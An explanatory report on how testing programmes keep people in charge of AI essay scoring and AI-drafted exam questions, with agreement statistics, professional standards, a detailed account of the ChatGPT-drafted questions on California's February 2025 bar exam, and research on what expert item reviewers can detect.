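# Human review of AI scoring and AI-written questions in high-stakes tests

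## Who decides: the places of people and machines in a test

Testing programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to write exam questions and to score written or spoken answers. Testing specialists call a question, together with its answer options or scoring guide, an *item*. Software that scores answers is a *scoring engine*. Most programmes that use AI for either job say that people remain in charge, but they mean quite different things by this. In one programme, a person reads every essay and the engine only cross-checks the result. In another, the engine's score goes directly onto the certificate, and a person reads a sample of the essays later.

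The difference matters most when the result has serious consequences. The National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional body for testing specialists in the United States, defines a high-stakes test in its *Assessment Glossary* as one whose results have "important, direct consequences" for the people, programmes or institutions involved. The stakes therefore depend on how the result is used. The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* gives the example of a high school exit exam, which is high-stakes if it determines whether a student receives a diploma. The same exam taken for practice would be low-stakes. *Technology-Based Assessment* (2025), a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, adds that a single consequential result can change a person's prospects and may be hard to undo. The chapter concludes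 that the case for trusting a score, human or automated, must be stronger when the consequences are greater, even if written answers make up only a small part of the test.

### How a question reaches the test

*Designing and Developing Educational Assessments* (Huff, Nichols and Schneider, 2025) describes the usual process for producing test questions. Developers write the questions with the help of subject experts, check them against set criteria, try them out on test takers and then analyse the results.

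A human writer or a language model drafts the question, the correct answer (the *key*) and the wrong options. A model can produce hundreds of drafts, and an editor chooses which to keep. The remaining drafts go to a *review panel* of subject experts, who check whether the key is right, whether a second option is also defensible, and whether the question belongs on this exam. AI tools can also flag ambiguous wording or near-copies of older items at this stage. The panel can reject an item outright, and its review is usually the last time a subject expert reads the question before candidates do.

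Then comes *pretesting*: trying items on test takers without counting the results. (NCME uses the term *field test* for a trial run of this kind.) Analysts calculate how hard each item is and whether groups of equal ability do differently on it. They also calculate its *discrimination*, meaning how well it separates stronger from weaker test takers. A simple index is

$$D = p_{\text{strong}} - p_{\text{weak}}$$

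where the two terms are the shares of the highest and lowest scorers on the whole test who answer this item correctly. If 80% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group get it right, D is 0.50 and the item separates them well. If the figures are 45% and 50%, D is −0.05. The strongest candidates are then doing slightly worse than the weakest, and an analyst will suspect a wrong key or a second correct answer. Many programmes prefer the correlation between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test, which reads in much the same way.

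Discrimination statistics can miss a wrong answer key. If the key repeats a mistake from the standard textbook, the best-prepared candidates will be the most likely to choose it, and the item will show good discrimination. Only an expert who knows the textbook is wrong can catch the error. Experts, however, can miss an ambiguity that shows up at once when a few hundred people try the question. A programme that skips pretesting has only its expert panel to rely on. Researchers are also working on computed substitutes for some pretest evidence. The announcement for NCME's session on this work, *Generative Psychometrics for Automatic Item Development and In-Silico Structural Validity*, calls generating the items "just the first step".

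Once the item is in use, the answers count toward candidates' scores. Analysts can still compute the same statistics from the live responses and drop a faulty item before they release results. After the release, a candidate's complaint is almost the only way left to catch one.

### How an essay gets its score

People do much of the work of scoring an essay before the candidate writes it. In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen describe the usual preparation for a high-stakes test. Experts carefully score sample papers for each point on the scale. Trained scorers then mark more papers using the scoring guide, or rubric, and two people score at least some of the same papers. Developers train the scoring engine on some of these papers and test it on others. Most engines need hundreds or thousands of human-scored papers. An engine's score is therefore usually a prediction of the score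 those people would have given.

After a candidate submits an essay, software first separates blank pages and gibberish from genuine attempts. *Technology-Based Assessment* divides the scoring of genuine attempts into extracting features of the text, evaluating them (for example, checking whether subjects and verbs agree), and combining the evaluations into a score. The developers of some scoring engines choose the features and can publish the weights. Large language models have no such list of chosen features, and even their developers may be unable to trace why an essay received a particular score.

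Human scorers can become involved at several later points. *Routing* sends selected answers from the engine to human scorers, typically because the engine's confidence in its score is low or because the essay is unusually short, long, repetitive or off-topic. A *read-behind* is a second, human scoring of a sample of answers, which the programme uses to monitor the first scorer. After results come out, a candidate may be able to ask for a *rescore*, a new scoring of the answer. Software picks the essays for routing, so a wrong score given with high confidence goes unchecked unless the essay falls into the read-behind sample or the candidate asks for a rescore.

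All these routes end in a *score of record*, the score that the programme reports and uses, whoever or whatever produced it. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) already noted that testing relied more and more on automated scorers to produce this score.

### AI-assisted and AI-final decisions

Most of these arrangements fall into two kinds, depending on whose score stands when the person and the machine differ, and on what happens if the person does nothing. In an *AI-assisted decision*, AI supplies a draft, a score or a warning, and a person makes the final judgement. The person's score stands, and there is no result without the person. In an *AI-final decision*, the AI's output takes effect unless someone steps in.

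The same distinction applies to exam questions. The decision to use an AI-drafted question is AI-assisted if the question cannot enter the exam without a recorded panel vote. It is AI-final if the question goes in unless a reviewer objects by a deadline, even though the same experts receive the same draft.

For example, the engine might give an essay a 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, while a trained scorer who reads it without seeing the engine's score gives it a 4.

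| Arrangement | Reported score | Whose score stands | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine only checks the human | 4 | The human's | No score |
| The programme averages the two | 3.5 | Neither | No score |
| The engine's score stands unless sampled | 3 | The engine's | The 3 goes out |
| The human sees the 3 first and confirms it | 3 | The human's, on paper | No score |

The first two arrangements, along with automated scoring alone, come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which ranks them from conservative to liberal. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) quotes the framework at length. Where the engine only checks the human score, a second person reads the essay if the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold. If the programme tolerates a one-point gap, it reports the 4. If it requires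 an exact match, the essay goes to a second person, and the reported score still comes from the humans alone.

Averaging does not fully fit either definition. The result requires a human score, but no person has endorsed the engine's 3, which counts for half the result. If the pass mark is 4, this candidate fails because of the engine's score. If the two scores were further apart, more readers would score the response. Some programmes then average all the scores, while others average only the two closest.

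In the third arrangement, normally no human reads the essay, so there is no human score of 4. If the essay falls in the sample that humans read, the programme may replace the machine's 3 with the 4, or it may use the 4 only for its monitoring statistics and leave the candidate with a 3. Both practices are read-behinds, and the statement "humans review a sample" could describe either.

Confirmation counts as AI-assisted by both questions, but a scorer who would have given a 4 may drift towards a 3 after seeing the machine's 3. This is an instance of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The file then holds a human 3 and a machine 3, with no record that the scorer would have given a 4. If the scorer would have approved any number on the screen, the approval is a *rubber stamp*. The two questions cannot detect this because they concern the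 rules, not what the scorer actually does. Detecting it takes either a second reading by someone who has not seen the machine's score or *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among the cases to measure how many a reviewer catches. The Center for Assessment describes a similar check already used in human scoring, in which programmes mix expert-scored answers into the pile and retrain or even dismiss scorers whose marks stray too far from the experts'.

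### Measuring agreement

The example has so far treated the 4 as the better score, but it may not be. All human scorers are "at least a little inaccurate", according to the Center for Assessment, and their rubrics are part of the problem. Under one rubric, a response earned a 3 only if it gave a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two supporting details from the passage. Under the revised version, it needed the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between scorers by up to 30%. In test theory, NCME defines a person's *true score* as the average they would earn over an unlimited number of equivalent tests, which nobody can observe. Programmes therefore compare how closely an engine agrees with human scorers with how closely human scorers agree with each other.

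The plainest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of answers to which two scorers give the same score. It treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 4, and it rewards luck: where almost every essay deserves a 3, two scorers who write 3 without reading will agree every time. *Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for both:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

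Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that received an $i$ from the first scorer and a $j$ from the second. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each scorer kept the same totals of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s but assigned them to answers at random. Squaring the difference makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

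Consider ten essays, one human scorer and two imaginary engines:

| Scorer | Scores for essays 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Human | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Engine A | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| Engine B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 |

Engine A misses two essays by one point each. Its exact agreement is 80%. Its squared differences add up to 2, compared with 15.8 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 2/15.8, or 0.87. Engine B misses one essay by two points. Its exact agreement is higher, at 90%, but its squared differences add up to 4, compared with 17.4 expected by chance, so its kappa is lower, at 0.77.

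Williamson, Xi and Breyer want kappa between engine and human to be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below kappa between two humans. The second condition matters because if two people agree at 0.90, an engine at 0.75 meets the first but still does much worse than a second person would. Wood and colleagues cite a finding by the test publisher CTB that an engine can have a high kappa but a low rate of exact agreement, because its scores are often one point away from the human's. CTB therefore also checks for a drop of more than five percentage points in exact agreement.

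None of this shows that a particular candidate's score is right. Engine B clears the 0.70 threshold, but the writer of the tenth essay has lost two of the three points between the bottom and top of the scale. With so few essays, the engine's lower average might reveal the error. But suppose there are twenty essays with the same mix of human scores, and the engine scores one 4 as a 2, one 2 as a 4, and the rest as the human did. The averages now match, exact agreement is 90%, and kappa is about 0.78, yet two of the twenty candidates have badly wrong scores if the human was right.

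Real scoring data have the same feature. In the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a report on the state's reading and language arts tests, every item met all the agency's criteria on a random sample of answers, but the engine did not perform well on answers where its confidence was low. The agency reasonably takes this as a sign that routing picks out the answers that people should score. It also means that the engine's average performance was satisfactory even though it scored one group of answers poorly.

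Agreement also shows only that an engine scores like its human scorers. *Technology-Based Assessment* warns that scorers may take shortcuts, such as avoiding the ends of the scale or judging responses by length. An engine that learns these shortcuts will agree closely with the scorers who take them. According to the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, an engine trained on one item often does not carry over to another unless it is retrained and rechecked, so a new essay question needs new evidence.

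### What the professional standards require

The main professional guidelines for testing in the United States are *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME publishes jointly with two other bodies, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Wood and colleagues collect several provisions that apply to automated scoring. Developers who score complex answers by algorithm should document what answers at each score level look like and the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm (Standard 4.19). Those responsible for scoring should document its accuracy (6.8), monitor its quality and correct systematic errors (6.9). They should also evaluate the precision of automated scores for all relevant subgroups of test takers (comment on Standard 3.8).

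Expert judges' opinions often form part of the case for a test. When they do, Standard 1.9 calls for a full account of how the programme chose the judges, their qualifications and training, whether they reached their decisions independently and how far they agreed. If the judges exchanged information, the account should cover how they may have influenced one another. The wording concerns influence between people, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a reviewer who has seen the engine's score before reading the essay. None of these provisions settles whether a person or an engine should make the final decision.

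All of them date from 2014. A revision has been under way since June 2024, when the three bodies named a committee (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a first session on the revision for April 10, 2026. At a later session in the same series, AERA and NCME planned to present major changes to the chapters on test development and scoring, and to hear members' concerns about them. As of early December 2026, no revised edition has appeared, and the official website still offers the 2014 text as the latest in English.

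## The California bar exam of February 2025

About 4,200 people sat the California bar exam in February 2025. Anyone who wants a licence to practise law in the state must pass this two-day exam. Half the score comes from written answers and half from 200 multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT wrote the first versions of 29 of those questions. The candidates did not know this, and neither did the California Supreme Court, which has the final say on the exam and on who becomes a lawyer.

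The exam became notorious mainly because the testing platform kept crashing. In response, the State Bar of California, the public body that licenses lawyers, adjusted the scores, which raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to about 65%. State lawmakers then required an audit. In *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the California State Auditor traced the multiple-choice questions from the first request to the final scoring. The 171 questions written by people went through much the same checks as the AI-written ones, so the case allows a comparison that testing programmes rarely publish.

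### Why a statistics contractor wrote questions

The State Bar used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit that makes the national exam. The Bar's admissions fund was running out of money, and the Bar hoped to save money by letting candidates sit the exam remotely. NCBE does not allow remote testing with its questions, so in August 2024 the Bar hired Kaplan Exam Services, part of the test-preparation company Kaplan, to write new ones. That left six months to write and check all the questions, a process that may take NCBE up to three years.

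Kaplan's contract called for roughly equal numbers of questions in seven subjects but did not list the topics within each subject. It also allowed Kaplan to draw on the question bank for the First-Year Law Students' Examination, which the Bar gives to some law students. Bar staff picked questions from this bank without considering which topics the bar exam needed. The first-year exam covers only contracts, criminal law and torts, and leaves out most of criminal procedure, including searches, confessions and the exclusion of evidence. The missing criminal law topics, which staff noticed in October 2024, made up half of that subject by weight.

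They turned to ACS Ventures, a firm of psychometricians (specialists in the statistics of testing) that already analysed the exam for the Bar. In August, ACS had recommended that a trial planned for November include 49 questions instead of 35. The Bar agreed but never changed Kaplan's order, and in late September it asked ACS to write the missing 14, two in each subject. On October 30, a programme director in the admissions office emailed ACS to request more questions, this time to fill the topic gaps, because staff had assumed that Kaplan would not have time to write them. Two days later, the Bar lost its last chance to order NCBE's questions as a fallback.

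The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025, describes how ACS drafted its questions. ACS wrote prompts for topics that staff had listed, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard format. It did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for entry-level lawyers, so the Bar's own reviewers were the first people assigned to check the law in them. Kaplan's questions came from a team of attorneys who had reviewed them several times before the Bar saw them.

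The exam used 11 of the 14 questions that ACS wrote for the November trial, along with 18 newer ones.

### Who knew, and what the contract omitted

The director of admissions and the office's special counsel had discussed AI drafting with ACS as early as May 2024, when the Kaplan deal stalled. The director was also copied on the October 30 email. According to the California State Auditor, neither told the Bar's executive director, its Board of Trustees or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which determines the exam's content. No written rule required them to. By the time of the audit, nobody still at the Bar could say who had made the decision. A Bar spokesperson, quoted in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, called the failure to inform the leadership "a breakdown".

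The Supreme Court had even less chance of finding out about the AI-drafted questions. In October 2024, the Bar asked the court to approve the new exam and attached Kaplan's contract. A commentary in the Daily Journal pointed out that under this contract Kaplan was to write the 200 questions and its use of AI would be "de minimis". The Bar's request named ACS's lead psychometrician but did not mention that ACS would write questions. The Bar disclosed the AI drafting in a news release on April 21, 2025, almost two months after the exam. The justices demanded an explanation three days later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025).

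AI drafting was not forbidden. In October 2024 the court had recommended that the Bar look at new technologies, including AI, that might make testing cheaper and more reliable. The Auditor therefore objects to how the Bar made the change, not to the use of AI.

ACS's December 2023 contract covered statistical services. The Bar ordered exam questions under the contract's catch-all clause for "other research, advice services, and studies", quoted in the Daily Journal's *State Bar did not mention AI in contracts for February exam* (2025). Neither the contract nor a November 2024 amendment that raised ACS's pay mentioned writing exam questions or using AI to do it. ACS therefore had no contractual duty to have a lawyer read the drafts or to meet any quality standard for them. Kaplan's contract, by contrast, contained terms on AI.

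### The checks before the exam

Panels reviewed the questions first. ACS designed the process and ran the meetings, and the admissions office chose the 17 panellists, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers. The volunteers met in Los Angeles for two days at a time to review batches of questions together. They judged whether each question tested the right topic, suited a new lawyer and was free of bias, and whether the answer key was correct and the other options wrong. ACS then told the Bar whether the panel thought each question was fine, needed revision or should be replaced.

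The panellists did not know who had written each question. This kept any prejudice for or against AI out of their judgements, but they also could not take extra care over the 29 questions that had reached them without a legal check. The professional standards for testing call for written criteria for choosing panellists, but the Bar had none. Staff mostly began with people they already knew.

The panels could only recommend changes. A single subject expert then edited the questions and confirmed the answer keys, in eight batches that covered all seven subjects. NCBE uses 14 such experts, two for each subject. The admissions office's programme analyst could not explain to the Auditor why the Bar had assigned only one.

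The expert's first review also skipped 23 questions that had been in the November trial. The Bar believed there was no time for him to check them before the trial, and afterwards it wanted to keep their wording unchanged so that the trial data would still apply. The second reason is sound, since an edited question may perform differently, but it arose only because the Bar had run the trial before the legal review.

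The admissions office also checked grammar and style. The Auditor found no weakness in this step, but the expert later found wording or grammar to correct in 60 questions. *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Bar's executive director, Leah Wilson, acknowledged that the agency had not copy-edited the questions and that she learned of some typos when she "saw it on Reddit".

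The trial took place on November 8 and 9, and the Bar put the 35 best-performing questions into the exam. The AI-drafted questions did well; 11 of ACS's 14 were chosen, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35. The other 165 exam questions were not pretested, whereas NCBE pretests every question before it counts toward a score.

Twelve days before the exam, the Bar asked its expert to review all 200 questions again. Besides the 60 minor corrections, he found six questions that might be legally inaccurate. The Bar had already printed the materials and uploaded the questions, so it changed nothing.

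The State Bar of California later told the state Supreme Court that at least one expert had reviewed every question for legal accuracy before the exam. This was true only because of the last review, which was the only expert review for 23 questions and came too late to change any wording. On paper, using an AI-drafted question was an AI-assisted decision, because Bar staff had to approve each one before it could enter the exam. In the last two weeks, however, every question stayed in regardless of what the expert found, whether a person or ChatGPT had drafted it.

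### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS checked each question against three targets: 30% to 80% of candidates should answer it correctly, its discrimination (measured as its correlation with the total score) should be above 0.10, and at least three of its four options should each attract at least 5% of candidates. ACS flagged 40 of the 200 questions.

ACS did not automatically remove flagged questions. It first removed all 17 questions with negative discrimination, then eight more to reach 175, the number of scored questions on the national exam. The Bar told ACS only afterward about the six questions the expert had doubted on legal grounds. ACS had already removed two of them and then removed the other four, leaving 171 scored questions.

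The figures by source come from the audit and from ACS's own analysis, which the Bar gave to the court in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits*:

| | AI-drafted (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| In the November trial | 11 | 24 | 0 |
| Flagged for performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
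| Left unscored for any reason | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Flagged but still scored | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The AI-drafted questions were about three times as likely as the others to be flagged. The gap in removals was smaller, partly because ACS removed some unflagged questions and kept 19 flagged ones. Of the 23 AI-drafted questions that counted, seven (30%) had been flagged, compared with 8% for each of the other sources. The Bar kept flagged questions where it needed them to cover a topic and where they did not reduce the reliability of the whole test.

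These flags are purely statistical, and ACS's analysis did not cover typos or factual errors. The Daily Journal's May 2025 article on the contracts nevertheless described the ACS questions as disproportionately flagged "for typos or incorrect facts". Of the six questions that the expert doubted on legal grounds, four came from Kaplan, two came from the first-year bank, and none came from ChatGPT.

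ACS also seems to have applied its targets loosely. It counted 13 of the 29 AI-drafted questions as missing at least one target, but the Bar's published figures for each question show that 20 did. For example, one civil procedure question had 29% correct answers and a discrimination of 0.09, yet ACS counted no AI-drafted question in that subject as flagged. The Bar did not publish the same details for all of Kaplan's questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stricter count would widen or narrow the gap. Negative discrimination is a safer basis for comparison because its cutoff is always zero, which leaves no room for judgement.

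### Was AI the cause?

Twenty-nine questions is a small sample, but chance is not a convincing explanation. If the 17 questions with negative discrimination were scattered at random among the 200, a batch of 29 would contain six or more of them about 2% of the time. If the 40 flagged questions were scattered at random, a batch of 29 would contain 13 or more of them less than 0.1% of the time.

It is much harder to say what made the difference. The AI-drafted questions did badly in just two subjects:

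| Subject | AI-drafted questions flagged | Human-written questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| The other five subjects | 1 of 8 | 19 of 135 |

Outside criminal law and torts, the eight AI-drafted questions were flagged about as often as the human-written ones (13% and 14%). At least seven of the eight had survived the November trial. (ACS wrote only two questions per subject for the trial, so at most four of the 11 that survived can have been in criminal law or torts.) The problems were therefore concentrated among the questions that ACS wrote to fill the late gaps, nearly all of which went into the exam untested.

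Those questions differed from the rest in several ways. ChatGPT drafted them, no lawyer had checked them before the panels, they came late, and they covered topics that the first-year bank lacked. Even within criminal law, where the comparison looks bad for the AI-drafted questions, those questions were largely on procedure, while the first-year questions were on crimes and defences. Procedure may be harder to test well. Other writers' torts questions also did badly, and all three of Kaplan's were flagged.

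The lack of a pretest cannot be the whole explanation. None of the 54 first-year questions was tried out in November, and the Bar says none had appeared on a first-year exam, yet only 15% were flagged. Most of Kaplan's questions were also untested. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that prompting ChatGPT in autumn 2024 and tidying the format produced worse questions than a team of attorneys or an established bank did. It does not show how the same drafts would have performed if a criminal procedure specialist had edited them before they went to the panels.

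### What the reviewers caught

The California State Auditor also checked what each reviewer had said before the exam about the 29 unscored questions. (Only six of these were among the 29 AI-drafted questions, and the matching totals are a coincidence.) The panels had found issues in 17 (59%) and called the other 12 fine. The expert's first review covered 25 of the questions, and he passed them all after making edits. The admissions office approved all 29. In his final review, the expert found something to correct or question in 13 (45%). The Auditor concluded that the process should have identified "nearly all questions with issues" and that it fell far short.

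The figures come from a Bar spreadsheet that the Auditor rated as "of undetermined reliability", and even if they are exact, they do not measure what they appear to measure.

A question can be unscored without being flawed. The Bar dropped eight of the 29 unscored questions because it wanted to count only 175. One of the eight, a first-year contracts question, had 66% correct answers and a discrimination of 0.23, both well within target. A panel that approved it was probably right, but the Auditor counts this as a miss. The Auditor's calculation also leaves out the 19 flagged questions that were scored.

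The calculation also leaves out the panels' successes. If a panel spotted a hopeless question and the Bar replaced it, that question never reached the exam, so it cannot be among the 29. Any question that an editor repaired after a panel found a fault probably performed well and counted.

A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. The panels found issues in 59% of the unscored questions. If they had also found issues in 100 of the 171 scored questions, or 58%, they would have done no better than picking at random. If they had found issues in only 17 of the 171, or 10%, the same 59% would be impressive. The Auditor reports "only limited correlation" between the reviews and the removals but does not give the panels' figure for the scored questions.

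The missing figure can be worked out for the expert's final review, in which he marked 66 of the 200 questions. ACS had chosen 25 questions to drop before it heard about his doubts, and it removed the last four because of them, so the fairest test uses only the first 25. He had marked nine of those 25 (36%) and 57 of the other 175 (33%). His marks therefore barely predicted which questions would fail statistically. This is not very surprising, since most of them concerned wording and grammar.

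The expert's job in the first review was to edit each question until it was acceptable, so the procedure would normally produce a 100% pass rate, and that rate doesn't prove that he approved questions without scrutiny. It is more telling that four of his six later legal doubts concerned questions he had already seen. Unless someone changed the wording in between, he had passed those questions himself.

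The Auditor argues that the panels should have found nearly all the problem questions, because they had to judge whether each question suited a minimally competent new lawyer and so should have noticed those that were too hard. But negative discrimination is a pattern in the answers of thousands of candidates, and reviewers cannot see it by reading a question. NCBE has 14 experts and far more time, yet it still pretests every question, which it would have little reason to do if expert review could find nearly all the faulty ones. The next section covers experiments on how much reviewers can predict.

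Some of the failures look like ones a good lawyer could catch. In three of the six AI-drafted questions that ACS removed, more candidates chose one wrong option than chose the official answer. In one criminal law question, 58% chose one wrong option and 28% chose the official answer. Results like these suggest that the official answer may be wrong or that a second answer is defensible, and the panels and the expert had to check for both problems. Yet the expert did not list any of the six as legally doubtful. The published records do not show whether he missed errors or whether the official answers were correct and the questions confusing.

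Conversely, none of the six questions that the expert doubted had negative discrimination. On one of them, a Kaplan question on criminal law, 90% of candidates chose the official answer and discrimination was a healthy 0.20, so on the statistics alone it would have counted toward the score. ACS had already dropped two of the six in its own review of the statistics, so the two checks overlapped a little, but each caught questions that the other missed. More of one would not have made up for a lack of the other. The Auditor's findings about the single expert, the missing pretests and the late final review are therefore strong, but the demand that panels find nearly everything is much weaker.

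### The Bar's defence and the conflict of interest

The Bar defended the scored questions mainly with statistics. It told the court that the 171 questions had a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.80 is the usual target. It also said that every question had gone through the same review, whatever its source, and that all those with negative discrimination had been removed. The remaining AI-drafted questions had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to 0.21 for Kaplan's questions and 0.19 for those from the first-year bank. Wilson said in a statement that the Bar had "confidence in the validity" of the questions, according to the Associated Press report *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (Fortune, 2025).

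This is a reasonable defence of the test as a whole but a weak one of the AI-drafted questions. Reliability measures how consistently a set of questions ranks candidates, and AI drafted only 23 of the 171. Reliability was already 0.87 with all 200 questions included, even the 17 that favoured weaker candidates. Since including or removing those 17 barely changes the figure, it cannot show whether the 23 AI-drafted questions were sound. The averages also cover only the questions that were kept. Before the removals, the AI-drafted questions averaged 0.13, compared with 0.19 for Kaplan's and 0.18 for the first-year bank.

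Critics objected more to who wrote and approved the questions than to the statistics. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine, law school, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "just unbelievable" to have non-lawyers draft the questions with AI. She also argued, in remarks carried by GovTech, that the Committee and the court had approved an exam with questions written only by Kaplan. Katie Moran, who teaches bar exam preparation at the University of San Francisco School of Law, said the Bar had paid ACS to write questions and then to "assess and ultimately approve" them.

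ACS was involved in almost every stage, though "approve" slightly overstates its role, since the panels reached their own verdicts and Bar staff made the final selection. ACS designed the validation process, trained the panels, ran their meetings and wrote up their judgements. After the exam it analysed the results and proposed which questions should count. The Daily Journal found agreements worth $502,000 between late 2023 and early 2025, and reported that one signed in March 2025, after the exam, provided $204,000 for evaluating the exam and its scoring. The Auditor described only an "appearance" of influence and a risk of "perceived conflicts of interest", and the Bar accepted that the risk existed.

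There is little sign that ACS hid poor results. The most damaging figures about its questions come from its own analysis, and it removed all six of its questions that had negative discrimination. More awkwardly, ACS dropped eight other questions by judgement to reach 175, four from Kaplan and four from the first-year bank. It dropped none of its own remaining 23 at this stage, although seven of them had flags. In criminal law, it kept an AI-drafted question with a discrimination of 0.03 in the score but removed a first-year question with 0.04.

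ACS had written its questions to cover topics that no others did, so dropping them could have reopened those gaps. An outside analyst might well have made the same choices, but because ACS was judging its own work, the Bar cannot show that ACS's choices were impartial.

### The new rules

The Supreme Court ordered the Bar to return to the traditional in-person format. The Bar restructured its admissions office. In June 2025 the Committee of Bar Examiners adopted written criteria for choosing panellists, which the court approved that December. The Committee also approved a plan to recruit 21 experts, three for each subject. The Bar had told the court that two experts would check each question, a third would decide if they disagreed, and professional copy-editing would be the last step.

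In November 2025 the Bar introduced a framework for generative AI, and the Board of Trustees must now approve any use of AI to develop or draft bar exam questions. This rule addresses the failure of governance, since two people in the admissions office could no longer let such a decision pass without telling anyone above them. It does less for the quality of the questions, because a Board vote would not have revealed that a criminal procedure question had two defensible answers. Finding such flaws depends on the larger group of experts and on whether they finish before the exam goes to print.

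The California State Auditor made six recommendations in July 2026, including a standard review process with enough time to make corrections before the exam, and the use of separate contractors to write, validate and score questions. The Bar agreed to all six but disputed some of the findings. In its 60-day response, which the Auditor published, the Bar said it was revising its procurement manual to prohibit any vendor from evaluating or validating its own work. The Auditor still listed all six recommendations as pending.

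The new rules may never apply to a full California bar exam. On July 15, 2026, the Supreme Court directed the Bar to adopt NCBE's new national exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, from July 2028. The Bar will still develop a separate California component covering seven areas of law, and the court expects to decide in July 2027 whether to include it in the bar exam.

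## Studies of what experts notice in test questions

The California panels' verdicts were only weakly related to which questions the Bar later dropped. Researchers have tested reviewers like these for decades. Experts are fairly good at spotting faults visible on the page but much worse at predicting how test takers will respond.

### Errors and writing flaws

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them questions with known flaws. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, Engelhard and colleagues (1999) gave 75 questions to 39 working members of a review committee. After training, the reviewers looked for eight cultural flaws, such as unfairly favouring men or women, and eight technical flaws, such as factual errors. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, measured against the researchers' classification. They were better at spotting cultural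 flaws than technical ones, and some reviewers were clearly more accurate than others.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because they also count the times a reviewer correctly reports no flaw. If a question has one of the sixteen flaws, a reviewer who ticks none of them is still right on 15 of the 16 judgements, or 94%. A testing programme mostly needs to know what share of wrong answer keys reviewers miss, and that share can be large even when overall accuracy is high. Wrong keys are probably among the harder flaws to find, because a reviewer has to work out the answer to notice one, whereas a stereotype can be recognised at once. A reviewer who sees the key beside the question may check only that it sounds plausible.

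In ordinary review, nobody knows how many errors the questions contain. A programme can make a rough estimate if two people review the same questions separately. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the second reviewer's six are probably about half of an estimated total of 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because an error that one expert misses is often hard for others to see too. The method also fails if the reviewers confer first.

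Experts often disagree about the general quality of a question. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians and medical educators to rate questions on medical imaging and radiotherapy. The raters' agreement was 0.18 on whether a question suited a medical exam and 0.07 on its teaching quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They rated only 24 questions, and if most of those were decent, there were few differences in quality for the raters to agree on. Still, a programme that lets one person approve or reject questions on general quality relies heavily on that person's taste.

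### Difficulty

The evidence on this task is much stronger because researchers can compare forecasts of difficulty with real results. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar (1983) asked four question developers at Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions from a test that colleges used to place students in English courses. The developers had 3 to 20 years of experience. In seven three-hour training sessions, they discussed questions, compared their estimates with the real figures and looked for rules that would explain the differences. They then rated 100 more questions in three hours.

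The four developers agreed closely, with reliability above 0.90 for their difficulty ratings and above 0.85 for discrimination. But the ratings were not accurate enough to replace pretesting. Bejar thought that would require a correlation of about 0.80 with real results. The developers had discussed each question before rating it and had all used the same table of averages, so they tended to make the same mistakes. They also could not explain why one question was harder than another that tested the same grammatical error. They found the training useful for their work but frustrating.

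A panel that offers its own consensus as evidence can still be wrong. In *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, two panels from different Swedish universities rated the difficulty of 267 questions for foreign-trained dentists, and their ratings correlated at 0.70 or more. The developers in Bejar's study agreed even more closely, but their predictions were still poor.

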